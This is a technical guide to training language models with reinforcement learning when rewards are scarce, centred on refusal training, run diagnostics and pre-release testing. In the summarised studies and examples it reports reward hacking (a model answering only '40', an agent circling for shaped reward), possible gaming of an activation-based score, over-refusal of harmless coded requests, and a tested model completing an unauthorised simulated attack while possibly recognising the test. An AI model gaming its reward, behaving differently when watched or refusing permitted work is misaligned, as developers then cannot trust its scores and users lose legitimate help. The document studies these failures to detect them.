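If every sampled answer to a prompt fails, reinforcement learning has no success to make more likely. The developer then has to supply the missing information another way, such as through a few written answers, easier prompts, a more finely graded score, a hint in the prompt or the model's own internal activations. Researchers have tested most of these repairs on mathematics, programming and text generation, but hardly at all on refusals.

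### A short warm start

Changing a training setting takes less work than any of these, so engineers often try that first. Razin and colleagues tested three such changes on NarrativeQA, the dataset where untrained models often continued the passage instead of answering the question. These were a higher learning rate, a higher temperature, which makes token choice more random, and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping that choice random. They compared these changes with a warm start, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning begins.

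| Training | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Temperature 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus with weight 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Warm start, then default settings | 0.537 |

None of the changed settings beat the default. A higher learning rate scales up every prompt's update equally, so prompts with nearly equal rewards still contribute almost nothing. Sampling with more randomness produces different answers, but there are so many possible answers that few of the new ones are better.

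A warm start works because the gradient of the supervised fine-tuning loss stays large even when the model almost never succeeds. In the refusal example, the system starts at w = −5 and refuses 0.7% of the time. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, reinforcement learning takes about 1,470 steps to reach a refusal rate of 12%, then about 225 more to reach 88%. Supervised fine-tuning reaches 12% in about 31 steps. At that point, 36% of groups of eight are uniform, down from 95% at the start, and reinforcement learning can raise the refusal rate from there.

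The initial fine-tuning stage can therefore be small. On some datasets, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned on 1% of the inputs for 40% of the usual steps, and reinforcement learning then still reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all the inputs. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning itself raised the reward roughly 5 to 18 times as much after a warm start as without one.

The experiments used small models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. The number of written answers may also matter more than the percentage, since 1% of 1,000 dangerous requests is only ten refusals. A developer who writes refusals for requests in code should also include some harmless coded requests with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse anything in code.

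### Too much supervised fine-tuning

A longer warm start is not always better. In Aphale and Liu's programming experiments, the version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with the longest fine-tuning had the highest success rate before GRPO and the worst results during it. It could still solve the problems before GRPO, when all five versions solved between 90% and 93% of them at least once in 64 attempts. But the longest-tuned version had much less varied output, and GRPO widened that difference. On the problems Aphale and Liu monitored, the entropy of the shortest-tuned version was about 4 times that of the longest-tuned one at step 10 and 12 times at step 400.

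The same recipe did not cause this damage in a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its four versions started with success rates of 35% to 41%, so no more than about 3% of groups of eight attempts should be uniform. After GRPO, each version solved 84% to 88% of the problems at least once in ten attempts. Long fine-tuning may therefore be risky mainly for a model whose success rate is already low, although the two models also differ in size and family.

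Adding a KL penalty didn't help the longest-tuned version, whose best result during GRPO fell from 52.7% to 46.1%. The shortest-tuned version's best result also fell, from 82.4% to 68.4%. Aphale and Liu tried only one penalty strength, in one run per version.

In the larger evaluation after training, the version fine-tuned for 1.9 passes through the data did best for both models. But the Qwen version solved 66.0% of problems at least once in ten attempts before GRPO and 64.3% afterwards, so the length of the warm start was not its only problem. A developer can save several versions during supervised fine-tuning and try a short reinforcement-learning run from each. This takes more compute than picking the version with the highest success rate, but in these experiments that rule picked the worst Qwen version.

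### Adding easier examples

A warm start requires a person or a stronger model to write good answers. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) excluded that option in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* They used a puzzle in which several branches run outwards from a central point. The model reads a list of connections between points and must write the route from the centre to the end of a given branch. With ten branches of ten points each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never sampled a correct route.

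The first four methods tried were plain reinforcement learning and three methods designed for scarce rewards. None solved the hard puzzle, but all four solved a version with three branches of three points, where the model was right about 20% of the time before training.

The first of the three methods, VinePPO, tries to give credit to individual steps of an answer. It estimates the value of a partial answer as the share of sampled continuations that end correctly:

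credit for a step = value after the step − value before it

If one in three continuations sampled from just before a step succeeds, and two in three sampled from just after it succeed, the step gets a credit of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If no continuation ever succeeds, every step gets 0 − 0 = 0, so the method cannot detect partial progress.

The second method, Rewarding Progress, uses another model to write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh used two helper models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard puzzles. About half of the steps then received some credit with the weaker helper, and 60% with the better one. The trained model still failed, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the trained model, so steps that helped them were of no use to it.

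The third method rewards a model when at least one of several answers is right, which should encourage variety. But when nearly every answer fails, the formula gives the failures very large negative weights, and the resulting updates degraded the model's text. A strong KL penalty early in training prevented this, but the model still did not produce a correct route.

Adding easier puzzles worked with plain reinforcement learning, provided they were the right ones:

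| Puzzles added to the hard ones | Result on the hard puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | Never solved |
| Two branches of five points | Not solved; the model often checked only two branches |
| Five branches of two points | Not solved; the model looked up the answer without searching |
| Five branches of five points | About 85% solved |
| All three kinds | The model learned to solve them |

The medium puzzles, with five branches of five points, require the model to follow a branch to its end, go back and try another. The same procedure works on the hard puzzles, and a model trained only on the medium ones solved about 65% of the hard ones. Once a model sometimes succeeds, ordinary training has a signal. Prakash and Buvanesh used groups of five answers, so at a success rate of 5%, about 23% of groups would contain both a success and a failure.

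It is often hard to know in advance which examples will teach a useful procedure, so they recommend mixing in all available levels of difficulty. This requires no new algorithm, but it uses much of the training budget on easier cases. In their mixture of four kinds of examples, only a quarter were hard puzzles.

The evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of some of the failed methods, and those methods might have done better with better settings. Their repair needs some easier examples that the model can already solve.

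For dangerous requests written in code, easier examples might use a simpler code or leave part of the request in plain language. The model should have to understand a request to decide correctly whether to refuse it. If every coded example is dangerous, the model can earn full reward by refusing every coded request, as it could by checking two branches in the puzzle.

### Graded scores

The methods that failed on the puzzle still derived all their credit from correct final answers. A judge can instead grade the failures themselves. Kim and colleagues, for example, score an answer on several criteria and compute

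score = Σ weight of criterion × score on that criterion

Suppose all eight answers to a dangerous request are harmful, but two of them leave out an essential quantity. A yes/no judge scores all eight as 0. A graded judge might give the two incomplete answers 0.1 and the rest 0. GRPO then assigns an advantage of 1.73 to the incomplete answers and −0.58 to the others, so training favours the incomplete ones.

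GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so two complete refusals among six failures would get these same advantages. It therefore reinforces a slight improvement as strongly as a complete one. This is useful if less detailed answers lead to refusals. But if the judge gives partial credit for a warning placed before complete instructions, the model may learn to add the warning and then stop improving. The developer should keep partial credit well below the reward for a refusal, and count refusals separately.

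Grading also needs failures that differ, so it doesn't help if the model gives complete instructions every time.

Another difficulty arises when training has two opposing aims, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Suppose half the requests are of each kind, the judge gives 1 for the right choice, and the model refuses every request with the same probability p. Its average reward is

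½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

The average reward is the same for every refusal rate p, so its slope is zero. Rewards differ within individual groups, but the updates from harmful requests raise the refusal rate exactly as much as the updates from harmless requests lower it. Finer grades don't help if they are equally fine for both kinds of request.

In a real network, a gradient remains for any internal feature that already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If those features are weak, the model may go back and forth during training between refusing too much and too little. Training on pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, each with a suitable written answer, teaches the distinction more directly.

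### Changing the prompt

Kim and colleagues use their two-answer comparison to change the prompts as the model improves. Before each pass through the data, if the comparing model rates both answers to a prompt as equally good, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the score. For example, it might require a product description to stay under 80 words. An answer that satisfies the longer prompt also satisfies the original, so the model still trains on the original task.

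They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4,000 prompts and used Qwen3-8B to adapt the prompts and judge the answers. The average score on three instruction-following tests was 49.1 before training, 50.5 after training on fixed prompts and 52.0 after training on adapted prompts. The gain is small, and the reported margins of error cover repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs.

This method makes easy prompts harder. For example, it could add plausible excuses to plainly dangerous requests that a model already refuses. Prompts on which every answer fails need to become easier instead. One way to do this is to add a safety instruction during training, such as telling the model to consider whether the request could cause harm, and to remove it for testing.

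The refusal example shows what this can achieve. Suppose the safety prompt adds c = 4 to the system's parameter w = −5. The refusal rate with the prompt is then σ(−1), or 27%, and the slope is about 30 times as large as without it. The result depends on what training changes:

| | Refusals with the prompt | Refusals without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27% | 0.7% |
| After w rises by 4 | 95% | 27% |
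| After w and c both rise by 2 | 95% | 5% |

In the second row, the model has become more likely to refuse in general. In the third, half of the improvement comes from a stronger response to the safety prompt and disappears when the prompt is removed. The training reward is the same in both cases, so the developer has to test without the prompt to distinguish them. If the model refuses 27% of the time in that test, or even 5%, training can continue without the prompt.

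A safety prompt is not enough by itself. All three of Latif and colleagues' main runs used one, but only ESPG clearly reduced unsafe responses. Adding a safety prompt takes almost no effort, but it helps only if the model already responds to it.

### Signals from internal activations

The judge receives only the finished text, but wrong answers may also differ in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while generating them. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, used these differences to rank wrong answers to the same prompt.

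Before training, they collected correct and wrong answers from the model, using 500 samples in total, and computed a direction:

v = average activations in correct answers − average activations in wrong answers

An answer's score is the dot product of its activations, averaged over the second half of the answer, with v scaled to length 1. If the scaled v is (0.6, 0.8), a wrong answer with average activations (1, 2) scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and another with (2, 0) scores 1.2.

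The method rescales the scores within each group and adds a tenth of each wrong answer's rescaled score to its advantage. If the group contained only these two answers, their advantages would be +0.1 and −0.1 instead of both being 0. The adjustment is small compared with the advantage of 2.65 that a single correct answer receives in a group of eight.

Chen and colleagues tested three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. On two sets of mathematics problems, their method raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. On programming, accuracy rose for one model, fell for another and stayed the same for the third. They repeated their supervised experiments with three random seeds but report a single result for each reinforcement-learning comparison, so the smaller gains could be chance. The method also adjusts wrong answers in groups that contain correct ones, so the overall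 accuracy doesn't show how much of the gain came from groups where every answer failed.

The extra computation is modest, but the model must already succeed on some prompts, because v is computed from correct answers. The direction could also reward the wrong thing. For refusals, it would raise the probability of the harmful answers whose activations most resemble a refusal, even though their text is still harmful. Because v stays fixed during training, a model might also learn to shift its activations along v without changing what it writes.

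Chen and colleagues also used activations to improve supervised fine-tuning. While the model trained on a reference answer, they shifted its activations from those typical of its own answer towards those typical of the reference, then removed the shift for testing. Over three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on school mathematics was 62.8% after training with the shift and 58.8% after training without it. In a separate check, random shifts lowered accuracy, so the direction seems to matter. The method might get more out of the few written answers in a warm start, but they did not test this.

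### Hard examples that stay unlearned

All these repairs aim to produce answers that earn different rewards, but a model sometimes fails to learn a problem even when its correct answers are rewarded. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied mathematics problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check of the answer.) They called a problem unlearnable if GRPO sampled and rewarded at least one correct answer to it but the model's success rate was still below 10% after training. To reduce the effect of chance, they trained each model three times and counted only problems that met this definition every time.

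| Result of training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed unlearned | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| Learned in all three runs | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| No correct answer in at least one run | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems. The rest changed category from run to run.

A shortage of correct answers does not seem to fully explain why the model failed to learn these problems. To test this, Chen, He and Zhao gave every group exactly one correct answer and seven wrong ones, replaying an earlier correct answer if the model had not produced a new one. The learnable problems then improved more slowly, but the unlearnable ones still lagged behind. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with groups of 64 answers, brought no meaningful improvement.

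GRPO's clipping and KL penalty were another possible cause, since both can limit how much the model learns from answers that start out improbable, but relaxing the clipping or removing the penalty made no difference. The correct answers to unlearnable problems were also no less probable at the start than those to other problems, and clipping affected all kinds of problem about equally.

Supervised fine-tuning also failed on the unlearnable problems. Chen, He and Zhao trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 800 correct solutions from a larger model, 200 of them to unlearnable problems, and its success rate rose only on the easy and learnable problems. In Razin and colleagues' experiments with small classifiers, supervised fine-tuning had easily taught what reinforcement learning could not. A classifier only has to produce one label, whereas a mathematics problem takes a long chain of steps. Making one written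 solution more probable does not necessarily teach a model to find its own solutions.

Chen, He and Zhao then compared the gradients that correct answers to different problems produce. A small training step along the gradient g_A of problem A changes the objective for problem B by about

η · g_A · g_B

If both gradients have length 1, this is η times their cosine similarity. Suppose a batch averages the gradients of 64 problems, including B. If the other 63 gradients each have a similarity of 0.7 with B's, the step helps B by η(1 + 63 × 0.7)/64, or about 0.70η. If their similarity is 0.05, the step helps B by only about 0.06η, less than a tenth as much.

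In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the easy problems had very similar gradients, while the unlearnable ones had low similarity with all other problems, including each other. This may be why training on the unlearnable problems as a separate group did not help. However, the model may represent these problems badly, which could cause both the low similarity and the failure to learn.

The quality of the reasoning supports the same conclusion. GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind correct answers and gave lower scores on unlearnable problems. In one case, the model being trained found the right volume for a region in space after mistaking the region for a flat square. The reward made this faulty reasoning more likely, even though such reasoning would rarely work on another problem.

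Easier examples did not fix this either. GPT-5 wrote similar problems for each unlearnable one and broke each one into smaller problems. The model learned the smaller problems well but made little progress on the originals. Training on the learnable problems first and adding the unlearnable ones later also failed. In longer runs, the reward on some unlearnable problems eventually jumped, but performance on new problems fell at the same time, which suggests memorisation.

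More promising evidence comes from mid-training, a large round of training on selected text before fine-tuning starts. Chen, He and Zhao compared a Llama model of 3 billion parameters with two versions mid-trained on 20 billion tokens. In both versions, the gradients of hard problems were more similar to those of other problems. They did not check whether reinforcement learning could then teach the models to solve the hard problems, and mid-training on 20 billion tokens takes far more compute than a short warm start.

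All these experiments used mathematics problems and models of at most 3 billion parameters. Refusals resemble one another much more than solutions to different problems do, so training on one refusal may help more with the next. But a model can also refuse by luck, for example only because it misread a coded request. Rewarding that refusal does little to train the model to refuse coded requests that it reads correctly.

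## Recognising a failing objective during training

An objective that gives a clear signal at the start can still fail partway through a run. Mean reward alone doesn't reliably reveal this, because a flat curve has several possible causes and the reward can rise while the model gets worse. A few other measurements, most of which training already produces, help narrow down the cause. Nearly all the evidence on how to interpret them comes from mathematics, puzzles and games, so the exact numbers may not carry over to refusals.

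### What to log

| Measurement | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Whether answers earn more than before | It depends on how hard the prompts are, and tricks can raise it |
| Shares of all-fail and all-pass groups | How many prompts give no update, and why | Both depend on the group size |
| Reward variance within groups | How much the answers to a prompt differ in reward | Chance and judge errors also produce variance |
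| Gradient norm (the gradient's length), separately for the reward and for regularisation | How strongly each part of the loss pushes on the weights | Noise has a length too |
| Entropy | How varied the model's choice of tokens is | Varied text may have little to do with the prompt |
| KL divergence from the starting model | How far behaviour has moved | It does not show whether the move was an improvement |
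| Answer length | Sudden changes in how the model answers | Shorter answers may be better or worse |
| Target objective on held-out prompts | Whether the safety property is improving | Small samples are noisy |

The two kinds of uniform group should be counted separately because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, only the all-fail groups contain no success for the model to learn from. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined an ordinary GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with groups of eight. Uniform groups occurred in 58.8% of the 16,882 training steps, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model does not outgrow the problem, but their percentages combine the two kinds of group, and the share would also rise if the model were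 learning to solve more problems on every attempt. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports such a rise in models trained to act over several turns, with more prompts giving nearly identical rewards as the models improved.

When successes are rare, a rise in mixed groups is an early sign of progress. If a model's refusal rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the mean reward grows by only 0.009, which is easy to miss on a chart. But in a batch of 128 groups of eight, the number of mixed groups rises from about one to ten. The share of mixed groups can be compared only between runs with the same group size. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), which logs all-fail, mixed and all-pass groups separately, gives the same warning.

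If the reward gives partial credit, the log should also include a count of complete successes. For example, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a reward that is zero if the program breaks an existing feature and otherwise equals the fraction of new requirements the program meets.

Measuring the target objective requires fresh answers to held-out prompts, preferably scored by a judge that did not supply the reward, and the sample must be large enough. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500. For a model that refuses half the time, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 answers and 2 with 500.

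Read together, the measurements separate four patterns:

| Pattern | Mean reward | Groups | Target objective | First thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Flat | Nearly all fail | Flat | The answers, and the code that scores them |
| Signal but no learning | Flat | Many mixed | Flat | Judge noise, and whether updates agree |
| Rising surrogate | Rises | Mixed, then more all-pass | Flat or falls | The highest-scoring answers |
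| Movement from regularisation | Flat or falls | Little variation in reward | Flat or falls | The two parts of the gradient |

### No signal, and signal without learning

The first pattern is the easiest to recognise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only on MATH problems it had failed in all eight attempts raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 30.9% to 31.9%. Training instead on problems it had solved at least once in eight attempts raised the average to 38.1%. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the unsolved problems lowered the average from 36.1% to 35.4%.

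A reward stuck at zero may also be caused by a programming error. Verma first checks the variance within groups, the code that extracts the answer, and any reward for correct formatting. For example, a program that looks for the words "I can't help" would score the refusal "I won't explain how to do that" as a failure. A model may be able to do a task even if it rarely samples a successful response, so the next step is to try one of the repairs, such as a warm start, before calling the objective unlearnable.

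In the second pattern, rewards differ and the gradient is clearly above zero, but neither the reward nor the target improves. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* cautions that the share of mixed groups does not by itself measure how much useful signal remains. Some of the variation may be chance. Wang, Gui and colleagues tested this in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice and sometimes slides the wrong way. Training only on the prompts with the most reward variance helped when the game's randomness was 50% or less, but the advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. At that level, high rewards came mostly from lucky slides. A judge that often makes random mistakes could have the same effect on refusal training.

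One way to detect noise is to split each batch at random and measure the cosine similarity between the reward gradients of the two halves. If the two gradients share a component of length 1 and each has independent noise of length 3, the similarity is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A similarity that stays around zero over many steps suggests that the updates are mostly noise, which calls for larger batches or a more consistent judge.

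If the halves do agree, the updates may still cancel between types of request, as when harmful requests raise the refusal rate and harmless ones lower it. In that case, splitting the batch by type instead of at random gives two gradients that point in nearly opposite directions. Other possible causes are a learning rate that is too low, a run that is too short, or lucky successes that do not generalise, which Chen, He and Zhao suspected for some mathematics problems.

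### A rising reward and a worse model

Reward over-optimisation produces the third pattern, and it can develop quickly. In one experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, a model trained on a single geometry problem. The judge checked only the final answer, so it rewarded an answer of "40" with no reasoning. Over 58 steps, the model's average answer length fell from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on the held-out MATH-500 problems fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Most of the shortening happened in the first 20 steps, before accuracy dropped, so the shorter answers were an early warning sign here.

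Length is not always a useful sign. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions, using a language model to score each answer against about seven criteria. At the best point in the run, answers to the validation prompts were a third shorter than before training and scored higher. The developer has to read some of the answers to learn what a change in length means. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and also recommends looking at each component of the reward separately.

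Rao and Callison-Burch's run later went wrong in a different way. They tested the model on 81 validation prompts every five steps. Its average score rose from 0.756 at the start to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. The score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass through the data to 0.698 in the fifth. A model that had learned to exploit its judge would normally keep scoring well with that judge, so this looks more like a breakdown of the training itself, though Rao and Callison-Burch do not establish the cause.

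The share of answers in the required format stayed stable and the KL divergence from the starting model remained below 0.003, so these measurements gave little warning. If the KL figure is an average per token, it adds up to as much as 3 over an answer of 1,000 tokens, so developers should record whether it is per token or per answer. Entropy, however, fell from 1.0 to 0.3, and in the later passes it fell along with the score. A developer who kept only the final version would have released a model worse than the one before training. Saving a version at each validation test avoids this, although the best of ten may have scored highest partly by luck. When a different judge scored fresh answers, the gain at step 25 dropped from 0.039 to 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

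### Movement from regularisation

Many training losses contain terms that do not depend on the reward, such as a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. When rewards barely differ, these terms can account for most of the update. The weights still move, and someone watching only the total gradient norm might think the model was learning.

The clearest test of this, also in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, used 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. GRPO training on these problems produced vanishing advantages, and the KL term dominated the updates. The paper plots the results without giving exact values. It concludes that such problems mainly limit how far a model moves and do little to improve it.

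The KL estimate given earlier, e^δ − δ − 1, has a slope of e^δ − 1, which is zero when the model is still identical to its starting version. A run with only uniform groups and a KL penalty therefore has almost no gradient to move the model. But in a mixed data set, useful updates on some prompts move the model away from its starting point, and the penalty on all the other prompts pulls it back. An entropy bonus can change the model from the first step. Optimisers such as Adam add to the effect because they scale up gradients that have been small for some time.

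Wang, Gui and colleagues measured the two parts of the gradient separately. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The part that came from the reward grew with the variance, while the part from the KL penalty and entropy bonus was about the same in every group. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, in four runs that each used only one quarter of the prompts at every step:

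| Prompts used, by reward variance | Success | Dependence of reasoning on the prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The paper describes success as falling steadily from the highest quarter to the lowest, but the lowest quarter did slightly better than the third. The large gap is between the upper and lower halves. Entropy would not have revealed this gap, since entropy was nearly as high in the lowest quarter as in the highest.

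The third column measures what Wang, Gui and colleagues call template collapse, in which a model writes varied reasoning that depends little on the prompt. To detect it, they compute how probable each piece of reasoning is under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, it should usually be most probable under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, reasoning unrelated to the prompt would match the correct one by chance 1.6% of the time.

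This match fell before task performance did. Across runs, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. That correlation is modest, so the test is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. It can mislead in refusal training, because the same short refusal can be appropriate for many dangerous requests. It is more informative for written reasoning, where a model might produce varied remarks about safety without considering what the user asked.

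### Diagnostic rules and fixed thresholds

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, turned some of these patterns into automatic rules. They used PPO to train small agents in grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a shaped reward, which pays for intermediate steps as well as for success. After a trial run, three rules checked the result and the language model revised the reward:

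1. If the mean shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2, the agent may be collecting intermediate rewards without finishing the task.
2. If both are below 0.1, the shaped reward may be too weak.
3. If success has improved by less than 5% after more than 1,000 episodes, the agent may be stuck.

The first rule suits cases like that of an agent that received a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. It walked in circles, earning a high reward but succeeding only about 5% of the time.

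The rule also raised false alarms, most clearly in simulated running and hopping. These tasks have no yes/no measure of success, so the recorded success rate was always 0. Since the reward was around 2,000, the rule triggered a warning after every trial, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

In the KeyCorridor grid world, success rose from 71% to 100% when Wang, Tang and colleagues switched off the first rule, which suggests more false alarms. But success fell to 18% when they switched off the third rule, even though that rule could not apply to trials of only 500 episodes. With three runs per setting, chance alone can evidently produce very large differences.

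No single cutoff worked best everywhere. With the reward cutoff in the first rule at 1.0 instead of 0.3, success was higher in DoorKey, another grid world (99% versus 80%), but lower in KeyCorridor (48% versus 74%), again with large variation between runs. It is also unclear how much the warnings themselves helped. When the language model received a general list of common mistakes but no specific warnings, success was 10 percentage points lower in DoorKey and 16 lower in KeyCorridor, but both differences could be due to chance.

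A fixed limit on uniform groups would be no more reliable. In the invented refusal data set, 72% of groups were uniform. Such a run could be learning well from the remaining 28%, or those groups could consist mostly of judge errors. A low mean reward does not prove failure either. In *BenchEvolver* (2026), a model trained on deliberately harder problems began with the lowest reward of three runs and improved steadily, while another trained on the original problems began with a high reward and soon levelled off.

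Crossing a threshold is therefore a reason to read some answers and check the other measurements, but seldom enough reason to stop a run. Changes within one run are easier to interpret than fixed levels, because the prompts, judge and group size stay the same. For example, if the share of coded requests where every answer in the group fails climbs from 60% to 90%, something has probably gone wrong on those requests, even if the average over all prompts has barely changed.

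### Two control runs

Even when the reward and the target both rise, the reward may not have caused the target to improve. Some language models have improved at mathematics when trained with random rewards. A control run with uninformative rewards shows how much of the improvement would have happened without an informative reward.

Random rewards don't push the model in any particular direction on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. The model still changes during an actual run because the run uses a limited number of samples, and clipping or a limit on answer length can push those changes in a particular direction. The model may also become more consistent at something it could already do.

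Most logged metrics would look normal during such a run. If the reward is a coin flip, 99% of groups of eight contain both passes and failures, the reward variance is 0.25 and the gradient norm is well above zero. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers within each group is a better control, because at the start it has the same mean reward, variance and share of uniform groups as the real run. If two of eight answers pass, two randomly chosen answers receive a positive advantage. If the refusal rate on held-out prompts rises by 12 points with real rewards and by 10 with shuffled ones, only about 2 points of the improvement come from the judge's verdicts.

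*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains models with random rewards to probe what they can do. Some of its runs use correct or inverted rewards for the first 50 of 500 updates and random rewards after that, to test whether the early rewards affect later training. Because they might, a control has to use uninformative rewards from the first step. In these experiments, the random seed also determines the test questions, so a fair comparison needs runs with matching seeds. Several seeds are better than one, because a single random run may drift in a helpful or harmful direction by luck.

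A second control tests whether the training program can change the model's behaviour. Suppose a model refuses coded requests 2% of the time and training does not change this. The developer chooses a harmless habit, such as ending an answer with a particular sentence, and uses a little supervised fine-tuning to plant it in about 2% of a copy's answers. The developer then trains the copy with the same program, rewarding the habit. At that rate, about 15% of groups of eight answers contain some with the habit and some without, so the habit should become more common.

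If the habit does not spread, the fault is probably in the program or its settings. The code may be attaching rewards to the wrong answers, the update may have the wrong sign, or the learning rate or budget may be too small to learn from such rare successes. If the habit spreads but refusals do not, the problem is more likely the refusal reward, the data or what the model can do.

A fixed sentence is much easier to learn than the difference between dangerous and harmless coded requests. A closer test would reward the sentence only in answers to coded requests about one harmless topic, such as cooking, and penalise it elsewhere. The model would then have to decode the requests to earn the reward, as it would have to do to refuse correctly.

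## Judging before deployment whether the objective was learned

A control run can show that the reward changed the model's behaviour, but the developer still has to decide whether the finished model is safe enough to release. Training scores are a poor basis for that decision, because they depend on the training prompts, the training judge and any aids used in training. A better basis is a separate test with the following steps:

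1. Write down the target objective and a pass mark before testing.
2. Test under deployment conditions, with safety prompts and other training aids removed.
3. Use a judge that did not supply the reward.
4. Count missing answers separately from refusals.
5. Sample several answers to each request.
6. Repeat the training with other random seeds.
7. Reword the test requests.

The objective "the model refuses harmful requests" is too vague to test. A testable version might require that fewer than one answer in 1,000 gives real help with a harmful request, and that the model refuses fewer than 2% of harmless requests. Setting these limits before testing stops the developer from choosing ones the model happens to meet. The condition on harmless requests needs its own scoring rule. In a small check on harmless requests, Latif and colleagues found no unsafe answers before or after training, but their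 rule counted refusals as safe, so a model that refused everything would also have passed.

### Deployment conditions

Latif and colleagues' GRPO run shows why models have to be tested without their training aids. With the safety prompt in place, the average reward on validation requests rose from about 0.85 at step 50 to 0.91 at step 150. Without it, the step-150 model was about as unsafe as the model it started from. The two tests also used different requests and sampling settings, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap.

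Ordinary settings can also change how often a model gives unsafe answers. When Latif and colleagues switched on Qwen3-1.7B's written reasoning, without changing its weights, the share of unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. For a version of OLMo 3, another open model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased the unsafe rate on one test set from 3.4% to 8.3%. If users can change a setting, the test should cover the values they are likely to choose.

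A product often adds filters and monitors to the model, and developers should test it both with and without them. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute without OpenAI's standard safeguards. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the safeguards were absent, these figures don't give the attack rate of the released product. The institute also noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Removing training aids doesn't solve that problem, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

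### Independent judges

Even judges that were not used in training can disagree widely. Latif and colleagues had three language models judge versions of OLMo 3. The table shows the percentage of answers from three of these versions that each judge rated unsafe.

| Version of OLMo 3 | Claude Haiku | GPT | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 33 | 28 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 46 | 41 | 20 |
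| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 67 | 31 | 21 |

With a limit of 30%, the base model would pass under Claude Opus and fail under the other two judges. Each judge also rated a different version as the least safe. Latif and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between judges, so the ranking appears more stable across their full set of versions than across these three.

An AI judge can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. When Claude Opus graded the same saved answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time in 98.7% of cases, but this doesn't show that people would agree with it. The developer needs people to label a random sample of answers, including some that the judge marked safe, to estimate how often it misses harm and how often it raises false alarms.

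A release test should separately report answers that the judge did not grade or received only in part, since these may include the most dangerous ones. One judge in the comparison sometimes declined to grade text about chemical or biological weapons, and Latif and colleagues excluded those answers from its rates. In their main tests, the judge received only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of a long text, so it could miss harmful instructions in the middle.

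### Missing answers

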